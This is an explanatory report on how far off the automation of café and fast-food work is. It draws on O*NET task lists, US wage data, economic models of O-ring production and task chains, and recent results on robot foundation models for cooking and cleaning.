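# Timelines and obstacles for automating food-service and similar jobs

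## What a food-service job consists of

Food-service automation is the use of machines for work that employees of restaurants, cafés, canteens and snack bars would otherwise do by hand, from taking orders to washing up. Kitchens have had dishwashers, timed fryers and espresso machines for decades, and ordering kiosks and phone apps have since moved part of the cashier's work to the customer. Robots that can handle food, crockery and mops are a newer prospect, and they could allow a café to open, serve customers and close with no employee in the building.

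How far off such a café is depends on what café employees do all day, much of which customers don't see. A *task* here is one identifiable piece of work within a job, such as making a latte or mopping a floor. *Auxiliary tasks* support the main product or service, such as cleaning, restocking cups, or receiving a milk delivery. Under *partial automation*, machines do some of a job's tasks and people do the rest. Under *full-workflow automation*, machines do every task the operation needs, including upkeep and dealing with mishaps, and no worker is on site.

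### The official task lists

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, breaks each job into short task statements. O*NET OnLine's *Fast Food and Counter Workers* lists 28 tasks for the largest food-service occupation and scores 27 of them for importance out of 100. Taking payment and serving customers score 85, and taking orders scores slightly lower. Brewing coffee and tea, sweeping, mopping and washing dishes, and ordering and restocking supplies all score 79. They rank above making sandwiches, salads and other simple food (77) and preparing cold drinks (76).

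Roughly fifteen of the 28 tasks involve taking orders and payment, preparing food and drink, and handing them over. The other dozen or so support that work and include several kinds of cleaning, setting and clearing tables, restocking, cashing up, training colleagues and checking food temperatures. O*NET's own division into "core" and "supplemental" tasks reflects how important a task is and how many workers in the occupation do it, so mopping counts as core and adding relish to an order does not. Virginia Career VIEW's *Cooks, Fast Food*, a state careers site's copy of the O*NET data, labels all 19 of the fast-food cook's tasks core, including deliveries and cleaning.

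O*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List* also gives 19 tasks for baristas. They include making espresso drinks, taking orders and payments, serving muffins and explaining the coffee blends, along with eight auxiliary tasks. Baristas clean the work areas and the seating, restock the displays, refill the customers' stand with paper goods, take out the garbage, order and receive supplies, check that the refrigerators are cold enough and make signs. According to My Next Move's *Data sources for Baristas*, O*NET collected these task statements from working baristas in 2015, and they include nothing about app orders or couriers waiting at the counter.

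The fast-food cook's task list, also from O*NET OnLine, includes tasks from other jobs. The cook runs the grill and the fryer, often with several orders going at once, but also takes orders and payment, serves at the window, pours drinks, takes in deliveries and restocks workstations. Counter workers also cook. In a small kitchen, a job title tells you where someone usually works, but whoever is free does what needs doing. A machine that takes over the fryer may therefore do part of several people's jobs without replacing any one of them. Serving workers must also be able to carry stock and equipment weighing up to 50 pounds, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers*.

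Shop work involves a similar range of tasks. In August 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) surveyed 500 people who had worked in a convenience store within the past year. METI's *従業員アンケート* ("employee questionnaire") reports that three-quarters were satisfied with the job. Dissatisfaction was more common among those who worked the most, and its largest cause was the amount and variety of the tasks.

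### Exceptions and very small jobs

The three task lists are weakest on things that go wrong. They omit dropped trays, jammed receipt printers and deliveries of whole milk when the café had ordered oat, though each can hold up other work until someone deals with it. They do mention shortages and complaints, and O*NET's questions about working conditions give some idea of how often customers are the difficulty. O*NET OnLine reports that 78% of counter workers deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day, as do 45% of fast-food cooks. In O*NET OnLine's *Baristas*, 53% answered "once a week or more but not every day". These percentages are rough. Another 17% of the counter workers met such people less than once a month, with hardly anyone in between, which suggests either that there were few respondents or that their workplaces were very different.

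Workers also have to decide what to do next. Nearly three-quarters of counter workers in the O*NET OnLine figures report a lot of freedom to make decisions without supervision. People learn the job in days or weeks, but a worker may be alone with a queue, a full bin and a beeping oven, and has to choose which to deal with first. Repair is hardly part of the job at present, with servicing mechanical equipment rated 9 out of 100 for importance. A kitchen with more machines would need more repair work, which the present staff don't do.

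A California lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of the small tasks involved in closing a coffee shop. A Starbucks shift supervisor named Troester sued over the four to ten minutes a day he spent closing the shop after he had clocked out. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *California High Court Rejects De Minimis Standard* (2018), a law firm's note on the case, he set the alarm about a minute after clocking out, took 30 seconds to leave, spent between 15 seconds and a couple of minutes locking the door, and walked his co-workers to their cars, which took another 35 to 45 seconds. Before setting the alarm, he ran a computer procedure that sent the day's sales and inventory figures to headquarters. On some nights he also reopened the shop for something a colleague had left behind, waited with colleagues for their rides, or brought in patio furniture mistakenly left outside, according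 to Morrison & Foerster, another law firm. The California Supreme Court held that Starbucks could be liable for paying him for this time.

Items like these make up the *long tail of tasks*, the many tasks and situations that are each rare or brief but together take up significant time. Some are harder to automate than others. Walking colleagues to their cars would be unnecessary if there were no colleagues. An electronic lock and a timer could handle the door and the alarm. The forgotten patio chair is harder, since a machine would have to notice it and then go out and fetch it.

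### Employment and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 3,854,050 fast food and counter workers in the United States in May 2025, with a median wage of $15.00 an hour, and 641,070 fast-food cooks, with a median of $14.85. The median for all occupations was $24.51. Together the two groups hold about 4.5 million jobs, nearly 3% of all jobs in the survey. The survey excludes self-employed workers, such as owners who work at their own counters. It includes baristas with counter workers, so the pay and headcount on the baristas' O*NET OnLine page are those of the whole group.

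Pay for counter workers varies widely. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, the lowest-paid tenth earn $10.98 an hour or less and the highest-paid tenth earn $20.51 or more, so the same robot would replace almost twice as much in wages in one place as in another. In the O*NET OnLine survey, 63% of counter workers worked less than 40 hours a week, so the amount of work a machine has taken over is better measured in hours than in jobs.

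The most similar retail jobs employ similar numbers of people and pay somewhat better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.9 million retail salespersons, with a median wage of $17.03 an hour, and 3.1 million cashiers, with a median of $15.81.

### Four events that share one name

People use the word "automation" for at least four events, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

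The smallest form of automation is a machine that does one task. An espresso machine grinds the beans and pulls the shot, and a person fills it, wipes it and hands over the cup. Automation of this kind has been around for so long that 47% of counter workers describe their job as moderately automated and another 29% as slightly automated, according to O*NET OnLine. The occupation still employs almost four million people.

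A larger step is to run a whole station unattended. A station is the part of a kitchen used for one kind of work, such as the fryer or the drinks counter. The machine has to fill order after order without anyone loading, checking or clearing it. A video of a robot arm pouring one good latte is evidence that the arm can do the task, but almost no evidence that it can run the station, because the video doesn't show how long the arm can work before it needs help.

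At a site that runs without staff, making the drinks may be the easy part, because the site must still handle milk deliveries, blocked drains and wrong orders. "Without staff" can also be defined in more than one way. A café with nobody at the counter by day and a cleaner at night has no staff during opening hours, but it has not reached full-workflow automation.

Finally, the number of people in an occupation can shrink, sometimes for reasons unrelated to machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cooks* projects fewer short-order cooks because restaurants are replacing them with more versatile restaurant cooks. Employment can also hold steady or rise while machines reduce the labour each drink takes, if drinks become cheaper and cafés sell more of them.

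### Why "full automation" is a poor measure

Forecasting questions often ask when some job or product will be "fully automated", but this measures the wrong thing. Automation comes by degrees, usually with diminishing returns towards the end, so the last person in a process stays for as long as keeping them costs less than doing without them. A driverless-taxi company that has cut its remote supervisors down to one for the entire fleet is not fully automated, although nearly all the driving work has gone. A forecast of the date of full automation is then a forecast of when that supervisor leaves, which may depend on a legal requirement or on caution after the technology has stopped being the obstacle.

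It may be reasonable not to count a person who only starts the process, but forecasters must then say how much human work an automated job can still include. Two forecasters who set different limits will give different dates for automation even if they expect the same events.

The argument needs an amendment for food service. A single supervisor shared among thousands of taxis adds little to the cost of each, but each café has its own last worker. At the median wage, that worker costs $120 for an eight-hour shift before payroll taxes and benefits, and where the crew was two people, half the labour remains. The last worker can therefore stay for years, as the argument holds, and still be a substantial cost. The number of paid human minutes per shift, with on-site and remote minutes counted separately, is more informative than whether the café is fully automated.

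### A café shift in minutes

To make such a count, suppose a small café has two workers on an eight-hour shift, or 960 worker-minutes in total. The café and its figures are invented.

| Work | Worker-minutes | Share of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taking orders and payment | 200 | 21% |
| Making drinks | 340 | 35% |
| Preparing food | 120 | 13% |
| Cleaning | 140 | 15% |
| Restocking | 80 | 8% |
| Deliveries, opening and closing | 50 | 5% |
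| Exceptions (spills, jams, wrong deliveries, upset customers) | 30 | 3% |

Orders, drinks and food take 660 of the shift's 960 minutes of work (69%). Auxiliary tasks take 270 minutes (28%), and exceptions take the remaining 30. Orders and drinks alone take 540 minutes, more than one person's full 480-minute shift, but automating that work would not necessarily mean the shift needs one fewer person.

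Few measured figures exist to compare with these. O*NET rates how important tasks are, not how long they take. *Quantification of Ergonomic Exposures for Restaurant Servers* put instruments on servers in three restaurants, but it recorded posture rather than tasks. The servers stood for 45% of the observed time, walked for 31% and sat for 25%. The closest measured split by task comes from Australian care homes. In most of the homes in *Costing Foodservices in Aged Care Is More Than Food Alone*, kitchen staff spent the majority of their time on cleanup and meal production. In one home, however, preparation for meal service took the most time and cleanup ranked fourth. The researchers found no existing record of the workflow in the last two homes they studied and had to help the staff draw one up, which partly explains why such data are rare. Staff from outside the kitchen also spent 16 to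 18 minutes per resident per day on food service, time that a count of kitchen jobs would miss.

A café that sells coffee in paper cups has less to wash than a care home that serves cooked meals on plates. Even so, the comparison suggests that 140 minutes of cleaning may be too few. Moving 100 minutes from drinks to cleaning would lower the share of time spent on orders, drinks and food from 69% to 58% and raise the share spent on auxiliary work to 39%.

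The volume of drinks is easier to check. Kaffeine, a London coffee shop, says three baristas could make 300 to 350 drinks between noon and six. If all three work the whole six hours, each drink takes between three and four minutes of barista time, including cleaning. At that rate, the invented café's 340 minutes of making drinks would yield about 100 drinks, or somewhat more because its cleaning is counted separately. That makes it a quiet neighbourhood shop, and a busier one would spend a larger share of its staff time making drinks.

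Kaffeine's baristas also clean as they go, which a table of this kind can't show. The table for the invented café counts each minute in only one row, but a barista who wipes the steam wand while the next shot pours is doing work from two rows. If a machine took over the pouring, a barista would still have to wipe the wand, and that would now need its own time.

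## Why automating most tasks can leave a worker in place

Suppose the owner of the invented café buys one machine that takes orders and payment and another that makes every drink. Together they take over 540 of the shift's 960 worker-minutes, leaving 420. But somebody now has to refill the beans and milk, rinse the milk lines and empty the grounds. If this added work takes 60 minutes a shift, which is a guess, the café needs 480 minutes of human work. That is exactly one worker's shift, so the owner can cut the crew from two workers to one.

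It is a tight fit. The sum treats all work as if it could wait until the worker is free, which is roughly true of restocking but not of a lunch queue for toasted sandwiches. One person can't make a sandwich and clean up a spill at the same time, so the owner might well keep a second person for the busiest two hours.

If the owner also adds robots that prepare food, clean and restock, they take over another 340 minutes, so machines do 880 of the original 960, or 92%. People do the remaining 80 minutes (50 of deliveries, opening and closing, and 30 of exceptions) plus the 60 minutes of upkeep, or 140 in total. The new robots would need upkeep too, so 140 is on the low side. Yet someone still has to be there all day. The owner can't hire a person for just the minutes when something goes wrong, because nobody knows at eight in the morning that a customer will drop a cup at 10:40 or that the oven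 door will stick at 2:15.

| What machines do | Share of original work | Human minutes left, with upkeep | Workers on site | Wages per shift at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 960 | 2 | $240 |
| Orders and drinks | 56% | 480 | 1 | $120 |
| Also food, cleaning and restocking | 92% | 140 | 1 | $120 |
| Everything, including upkeep | 100% | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The ordering and drinks machines save $120 a shift. The robots that cook, clean and restock do more than a third of the original work but save nothing. Automating the last 140 minutes of work saves another $120. Until then, the café pays a person $120 for those 140 minutes, or about $51 an hour, and an owner who buys a mopping robot to replace hours of mopping will still have the same wage bill.

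This effect depends a good deal on the size of the site. A restaurant with ten people on shift could cut them one at a time as machines took over more work, until only one was left to do the remaining tasks. A small café would be down to one worker almost at once.

### One worker for three cafés

Cafés could share the last worker. Three such cafés, ten minutes apart, have a total of 420 minutes of leftover work, which leaves 60 minutes of an eight-hour shift for travel. The worker could spend 70 minutes at each café and repeat the round after four hours, making six ten-minute trips in the day. Each café's daily wage bill would fall from $120 to $40.

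In each four-hour round, however, the worker is at a given café for 70 minutes and away for 170. If a typical exception takes five minutes to fix, each café has six per shift, and about four of them will happen while the worker is away. Those four wait 85 minutes on average. A sticky table can wait that long, but a jam in the only coffee machine stops sales. At about 100 drinks a shift, 85 minutes without sales means about 18 fewer drinks, or roughly $90 at $5 each, compared with the $80 in wages saved by sharing the worker. The actual loss is smaller because the café keeps the unused ingredients and some customers will come back, but one such jam per shift would still use up much of the saving.

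A worker covering three cafés has no spare minutes in the schedule to leave other work and go to a jam, and about 13 exceptions a shift will happen at a café where the worker isn't. Two cafés are more manageable. Their leftover work takes 280 minutes, and the other 200 would cover twenty trips. Wages are then $60 per café, and the worker can usually arrive within ten minutes unless both cafés have trouble at once.

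Autor's lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) present Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs's version of an economic model of this kind of sharing. Workers, or AI agents, handle routine problems and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fixed amount of time on each request. How many agents one solver can support depends on how often they ask and how long each request takes. In the cafés, a worker who must turn up in person can cover far fewer sites than one who can help through a camera, because the trip adds to the time each request takes. Autor calls the model elegant but "profoundly reductive". In the model, solvers are valuable for what they know, so it misses that the café needs its last worker mostly to be in the building.

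### When one bad task spoils the rest

The count of minutes also leaves out quality. A dirty cup ruins an otherwise perfect latte. Economists call this *O-ring production*, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) work out what happens when machines take over some of the tasks.

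The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model step by step. A job has *n* tasks, and output is the product of their qualities:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker has *h* hours to divide among the tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds *a* to its quality. Since the tasks are alike, the best plan is to give each one *h/n* hours, and output is then (*ah/n*)ⁿ. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. Once machines do *k* of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the other *n − k*, and output becomes

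Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a hypothetical job, a worker splits an eight-hour shift equally among four tasks. Each hour spent on a task raises its quality by 0.3, so each task gets two hours and reaches a quality of 0.6. The machines also reach 0.6, exactly matching the worker's quality before automation.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
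|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | none | none | 0.13 |

Output more than doubles with the first machine, even though the machine is no better than the worker, because the worker now has more time for the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Because of it, even a machine with a quality of 0.26, less than half the worker's, would raise output a little here.

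Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model, all of which the small case illustrates. First, automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so estimates made task by task will be wrong. The first machine adds 0.18 to output, the second adds 0.21 and the third adds nothing. Second, firms may have to adopt machines in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. If renting a machine cost the equivalent of 0.19 in output, one machine would lose money but two together would make a small profit. Third, labour income can rise under partial automation, because the value of the whole product depends on the few tasks left to the worker. Replacing the worker on the last task with a 0.6 machine would reduce output from 0.52 back to 0.13.

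In the same paper, Gans and Goldfarb criticize exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. They argue that if tasks combine by multiplication, adding up the exposed ones will overstate how many workers lose their jobs.

The multiplication applies to a café up to a point. Dirty cups, spoiled milk or a wrong order can each ruin a sale, so a machine that is bad at preventing any one of them needs a person nearby. The focus mechanism looks weaker in a café because it assumes that extra time keeps improving quality, as it might for the hypothetical lawyer in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, who is freed from document review to think about strategy. Wiping a table for four minutes instead of two hardly makes it cleaner. The café's last worker, with 140 minutes of work in a 480-minute shift, would spend much of the freed time waiting, so automation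 wouldn't necessarily raise their pay.

Pay also depends on which tasks automation removes. Gans, drawing on David Autor and Neil Thompson, writes that if automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people can do the remaining work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, wages can fall while employment rises. A barista whose machine made the lattes and who was left to mop the floor would have a job that was easier to get and probably worse paid. The job would be harder to get and probably better paid if the remaining work were diagnosing faults in a milk pump.

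The model is more useful for working out what firms will invest in. The aleximas newsletter gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm that automates it still has to keep the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage for the same $10 million. Jobs made up of a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, are therefore at more risk than their exposure scores suggest, and jobs with many complementary tasks are at less. By this reasoning, a counter worker's job, with 28 official tasks, is nearer the safe end despite its low pay.

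Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, describes a different mechanism that produces a similar pattern. Doing one task can make people better at related tasks. For example, a barista who has been making drinks all morning knows that the oat milk is running out, unlike someone who comes in to fix a jam. Workers may therefore keep doing some automatable tasks to stay good at the others, so the first few machines add little or nothing to output. Automating the remaining related tasks adds more.

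### Task chains

The order of tasks also matters. A machine that does ten tasks in a row may need a person only at the end, but if those tasks are scattered among human work, it may need a person ten times. Demirer, Horton and colleagues develop a theory of this for work done by AI in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Their smallest unit is a "step", about the size of one task in the O*NET lists. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and check the result, with the AI trying again each time it fails. If the AI does several consecutive steps and the person checks only the last, those steps form a *task chain*.

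A longer chain needs no more checking per attempt than a short one, but it is less likely to succeed. If the final check takes *t* minutes and the steps work with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, the expected human time is *t* divided by the product of those probabilities.

One example from the paper has three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the unit is arbitrary). The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a chain and only the final result is checked, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. A person would be faster at the middle step alone, but giving it to a person would break the chain and bring back 25 minutes of work on the first step.

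That chain takes almost four attempts on average to succeed. In software a failed attempt may waste almost nothing, and in the model it wastes only the time spent checking. A robot that needs four attempts to make a latte wastes three drinks and keeps the customer waiting. Chains in a kitchen therefore need far more reliable steps than chains in an office. Even if each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, the robot still spoils about one drink in ten.

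Chains break up when the steps that are easy for AI are scattered among harder ones. In another example, two steps are fairly easy for the AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to use no AI at all, which takes 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. The February 2026 version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. Much of a lecturer's work is preparation that AI could do in one run, while a tutor's preparation is mixed in with questions and answers from the student.

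Making a latte resembles the lecturer's preparation because grinding, brewing, steaming and pouring are consecutive steps that can all happen inside one cabinet. Most of the auxiliary work resembles tutoring. A barista wipes the steam wand between drinks, notices a full bin on the way to a table and puts out napkins on the way back. A robot could do each of these tasks and still save little if a person had to move it from one to the next.

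Improvements in AI can also have little visible effect for a while and then suddenly bring larger savings. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. It then uses AI only on the easy step until quality reaches about 0.92, when it chains the two steps and the savings from each further improvement jump. This agrees with the bundled adoption in the O-ring model.

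The evidence for chains comes from two datasets. For O*NET occupations, Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up with Anthropic's records of what people used its Claude chatbot for. They had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The second dataset has 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in an order practitioners wrote down. Runs of AI-executed steps averaged 1.45 steps in the O*NET data and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most runs were a single step.

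Neighbouring tasks mattered somewhat more. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. These estimates control for differences between occupation families or task types. The effect is fair-sized, given that AI did only about 13% of all O*NET tasks, but it disappeared for tasks two places away.

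The results were mixed on whether scattered steps get automated less, which is the question that matters most for cafés. Among business processes, one standard deviation more scatter was associated with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less use of AI. Across 872 occupations, the estimates in the October version of the paper were close to zero and not statistically significant, although the February version had reported a clear effect. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up where people recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but the researchers had to take the AI labels for the business data from the nearest O*NET task, which weakens that evidence. All the results are associations, and they concern people who work at computers.

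### When the leftover work can go elsewhere

The argument so far assumes that the leftover tasks stay together in one job at one site, but often they don't have to. Demirer and colleagues ask why a professor wipes the board when the university could pay someone much less to do it. Handing off the task would take time, because the professor would have to find the cleaner and explain what to wipe while the lecture waited. In one of their examples with three tasks, using a separate worker for each is cheapest if hand-offs take no time (it costs 9, against 16 for merging the first two tasks). Once hand-offs take time, merging is slightly cheaper, at 18 against 18.5. In a café the case for splitting is weaker still, since the person who would wipe the tables earns about as much as the person who makes the coffee.

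A hand-off costs much less when the café is closed or the work can wait. Of the 140 leftover minutes, 110 go to deliveries, opening, closing and upkeep, which are fairly predictable. If suppliers deliver overnight and timers control the doors, a contractor could do all of this in one visit. Four visits and four ten-minute trips fill a shift exactly and cost each café $30. The other 30 minutes are exceptions. One person on call for three cafés would spend 15 minutes on each exception, including the trip, for a total of 270 minutes a shift. This would cost each café another $40. The total of $70 compares with $120 for a worker on site and $40 for the worker who makes rounds. If exceptions arrive at random, the on-call worker gets to them in about 20 minutes on average, instead of 85.

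These sums depend on several cafés being close together and using the same machines. A chain in a city centre could meet these conditions, as could independent cafés that hired the same contractor, but a lone café on a country road could not.

Firms do redraw jobs in this way. In an example from Gans, a hospital where AI starts to read the scans might broaden the radiologist's job to include overseeing the AI, or split the remaining work between a clinician and a specialist. Gans (2026) treats the subject more formally in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, and finds that gradual technical change shifts tasks between jobs with only a small saving in cost, while standardised interfaces can reorganise the jobs all at once. The equivalent for cafés might be machines that all report faults in the same form and accept the same spare parts, so that one technician could look after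 a district.

Whether a task needs someone on site therefore depends on how long it can wait and how much else stops in the meantime. Topping up the napkins and mopping after closing time are nearly separable from making coffee, which to an economist means that doing them badly takes little away from the value of the drink. Clearing up broken glass by the door isn't separable, because it can't wait and nobody should walk past the glass until it's gone.

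### Simpler service and the elevator operator

An owner can also get rid of a task without automating it. A café can stop serving toasted sandwiches so that no one has to clean a toaster, or remove its seats so that no one has to wipe tables. A refund button can save staff from arguing with customers about bad drinks. It also weakens the O-ring logic, because a spoiled latte then wastes one drink and no staff time. Removing enough tasks leaves a vending machine, which already runs for days unattended. Whether customers will accept the simpler service depends partly on the price and partly on what they came for.

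Some of the work moves to the customer. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) does not count the airline ticket kiosk as automation, because passengers now do what the agents used to do and the total amount of labour may even rise. By that definition, if customers in the invented café typed in their own orders, part of the 200 minutes of order-taking would not be automated, though the owner would still save the wages.

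Bessen also followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, 32 occupations disappeared for the first reason and five for the second.

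Elevator operators, the exception, fit the theory well because their job had very few tasks, and passengers could do the main one by pressing a button. Replacing them still took a long time. According to an NPR account cited by Fox News, automatic elevators date from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable in them.

It is easy to read too much into this count, however. An occupation counts as surviving if the census still lists it under some name, even if most of its workers have gone. Desktop publishing, for instance, left the United States with fewer typesetters and more graphic designers, who took over page composition. The count also stops at 2010, before current AI, and Bessen acknowledged that new technology might one day automate whole jobs. Still, he could point to a recent forecast that had failed. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of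 machine-learning researchers, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and couriers. Three years later, none of them had been completely automated.

Partial automation can increase or reduce the number of jobs. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers grew because cloth became much cheaper and people bought much more of it. Bessen notes that barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19%, and that the number of cashiers has grown since scanners spread in the 1980s. Whether partial automation would also increase the number of café jobs depends on how much more coffee people would buy at a lower price.

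## How well robots clean, restock and prepare food

In the invented café, robots took on 340 minutes of food preparation, cleaning and restocking per shift. Real robots have done many of these tasks, mostly in laboratories and company demonstrations, but they are much further along on some than on others.

### From camera images to movements

A factory robot can repeat one programmed movement all day because each part arrives in the same place, but dirty cups are left in different places. Robots that handle cups, cloths and food now mostly run on *robot foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots in particular tasks. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which, according to the AI company Anthropic, turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

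*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from Physical Intelligence, a US start-up. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, a language component picks the next small job, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator then draws what the cameras should show once the door is open, because a picture can specify details the words leave out, such as how to hold the handle. The main model takes in the picture, the instruction, up to four camera views, some frames from the past few seconds and the positions of the robot's joints. It then computes the next 50 small movements, which take about a second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newly computed set, so it can respond two or three times a second if a cup slides or a door swings back.

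A part of the model called the action expert generates the movements. It starts with random numbers in place of the 50 movements and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible motion. This technique, *flow matching*, helps when there are several good ways to act. If the robot reaches around a cup from the left in half the training examples and from the right in the other half, a model that averaged them would drive the gripper into the cup.

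In training, developers adjust the model so that the movements in recorded robot runs become more probable. In symbols, they maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C)

where *a* is the recorded sequence of movements, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors registered just before, *C* is the instruction and other context, and π is the probability the model assigns to those movements. (Flow matching maximises an approximation of this.) Many of the recordings come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot at a distance. Ai and colleagues also used attempts by earlier models, video of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web.

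Some of those attempts were failures, which are useful only if the model can tell them apart from successes, so staff marked mistakes in the recordings and scored each run's quality from 1 to 5. When the robot works, its context always specifies top quality and no mistakes. To test the labels, the researchers trained models to fold T-shirts and shorts on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as worse recordings were added if the models had the labels, but could get worse if they didn't.

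The hardest tasks still require *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of one task. General training teaches a model roughly how to hold a cloth or open a door, but a hard task depends on details, such as how far a particular lever moves, that a model can usually learn only from examples of that task. π0.7 is a partial exception. Without fine-tuning, it matched specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. But its training data included runs recorded by those specialists, so someone still had to train the specialists first. When the researchers left out all the runs that earlier models had made on their own, π0.7's performance dropped.

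Physical Intelligence still expects customers to fine-tune its models. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a scheme, announced in October, in which a company uploads its own demonstrations, trains a model, tries it on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One customer had a robot smoothing the edges of small parts after four days. Physical Intelligence's partners include two makers of food robots, CloudChef and Chef Robotics. Most of the applications ran on models in the cloud, and some customers had trouble with their network connections. In a café, this could stop a robot while it is holding a full cup.

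### Epoch AI's ratings

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published in February by the research group Epoch AI, rated the best available robot's ability at each of 14 tasks on a five-level scale. It counted only robots that act without human control.

| Rating | Meaning | Tasks with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments, and core abilities are unproven | Cooking simple meals |
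| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled places | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking and placing goods |

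Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be *transfer*, a robot's ability to work with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training. Most demonstrations use a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume no transfer unless a test shows it. A warehouse needs little transfer because its owner can arrange everything around the robot, and a café owner can do the same behind the counter but not at the tables.

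Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In a café, whether longer hours make up for slower work depends on the task. The invented café has 140 minutes of cleaning per shift. A robot four times slower than a person would need a little over nine hours for it, which would fit overnight, but one ten times slower would need more than 23. Longer hours don't help with tasks done while a customer waits, such as making a sandwich.

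Published success rates for robots vary widely. Ticong (2026) cites an 88% failure rate on household tasks from Stanford's AI Index, while Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. A rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and how much practice the robot has had. The newsletter article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that comparing robots directly is expensive because testers need real hardware or a large simulation, and with real hardware someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Most of the published figures come from the companies that built the robots.

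### Preparing food

Cooking got the lowest rating partly because Epoch AI's test is demanding. The robot must make a simple sandwich such as a BLT, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping, and must learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Rivière and Denain found robots that could make an omelette, cook shrimp or make a peanut butter sandwich, but none that had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised machines such as the Thermomix. Speed was less of a problem. The peanut butter sandwich took two and a half times as long as a person needs. Zippy, a set of robot arms that some chefs use to cook meat, works at about 60% of human speed, though in its demonstrations people had peeled and cut the ingredients.

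The π0.7 results, from April 2026, narrow some of these gaps. The model can peel cucumbers and carrots and thinly slice zucchini. In the espresso test, the robot had to dispense and tamp the grounds, lock the filter handle into the machine, pull a double shot and set the cup on a saucer. The test did not include milk, so making a latte would take further skills.

Ai and colleagues also tried kitchen tasks for which they had collected no robot data. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press or scoop rice into a cooker without coaching. Longer jobs, such as toasting a bagel or cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for a single instruction, so a person had to coach the robot through them with steps such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the language component to give those instructions itself, and the robot did about as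 well as it had with a coach. Teaching a recipe this way takes little work because nobody has to teleoperate the arms.

The success rate on new tasks was lower, at 60 to 80%. At 70%, a café that toasted 20 bagels a day would have about six failures a day. Some of the tasks may also not be entirely new to the model. The robot recordings contained no air fryer runs of this kind, but similar appliances appeared in the human video and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, it is hard to say what it leaves out.

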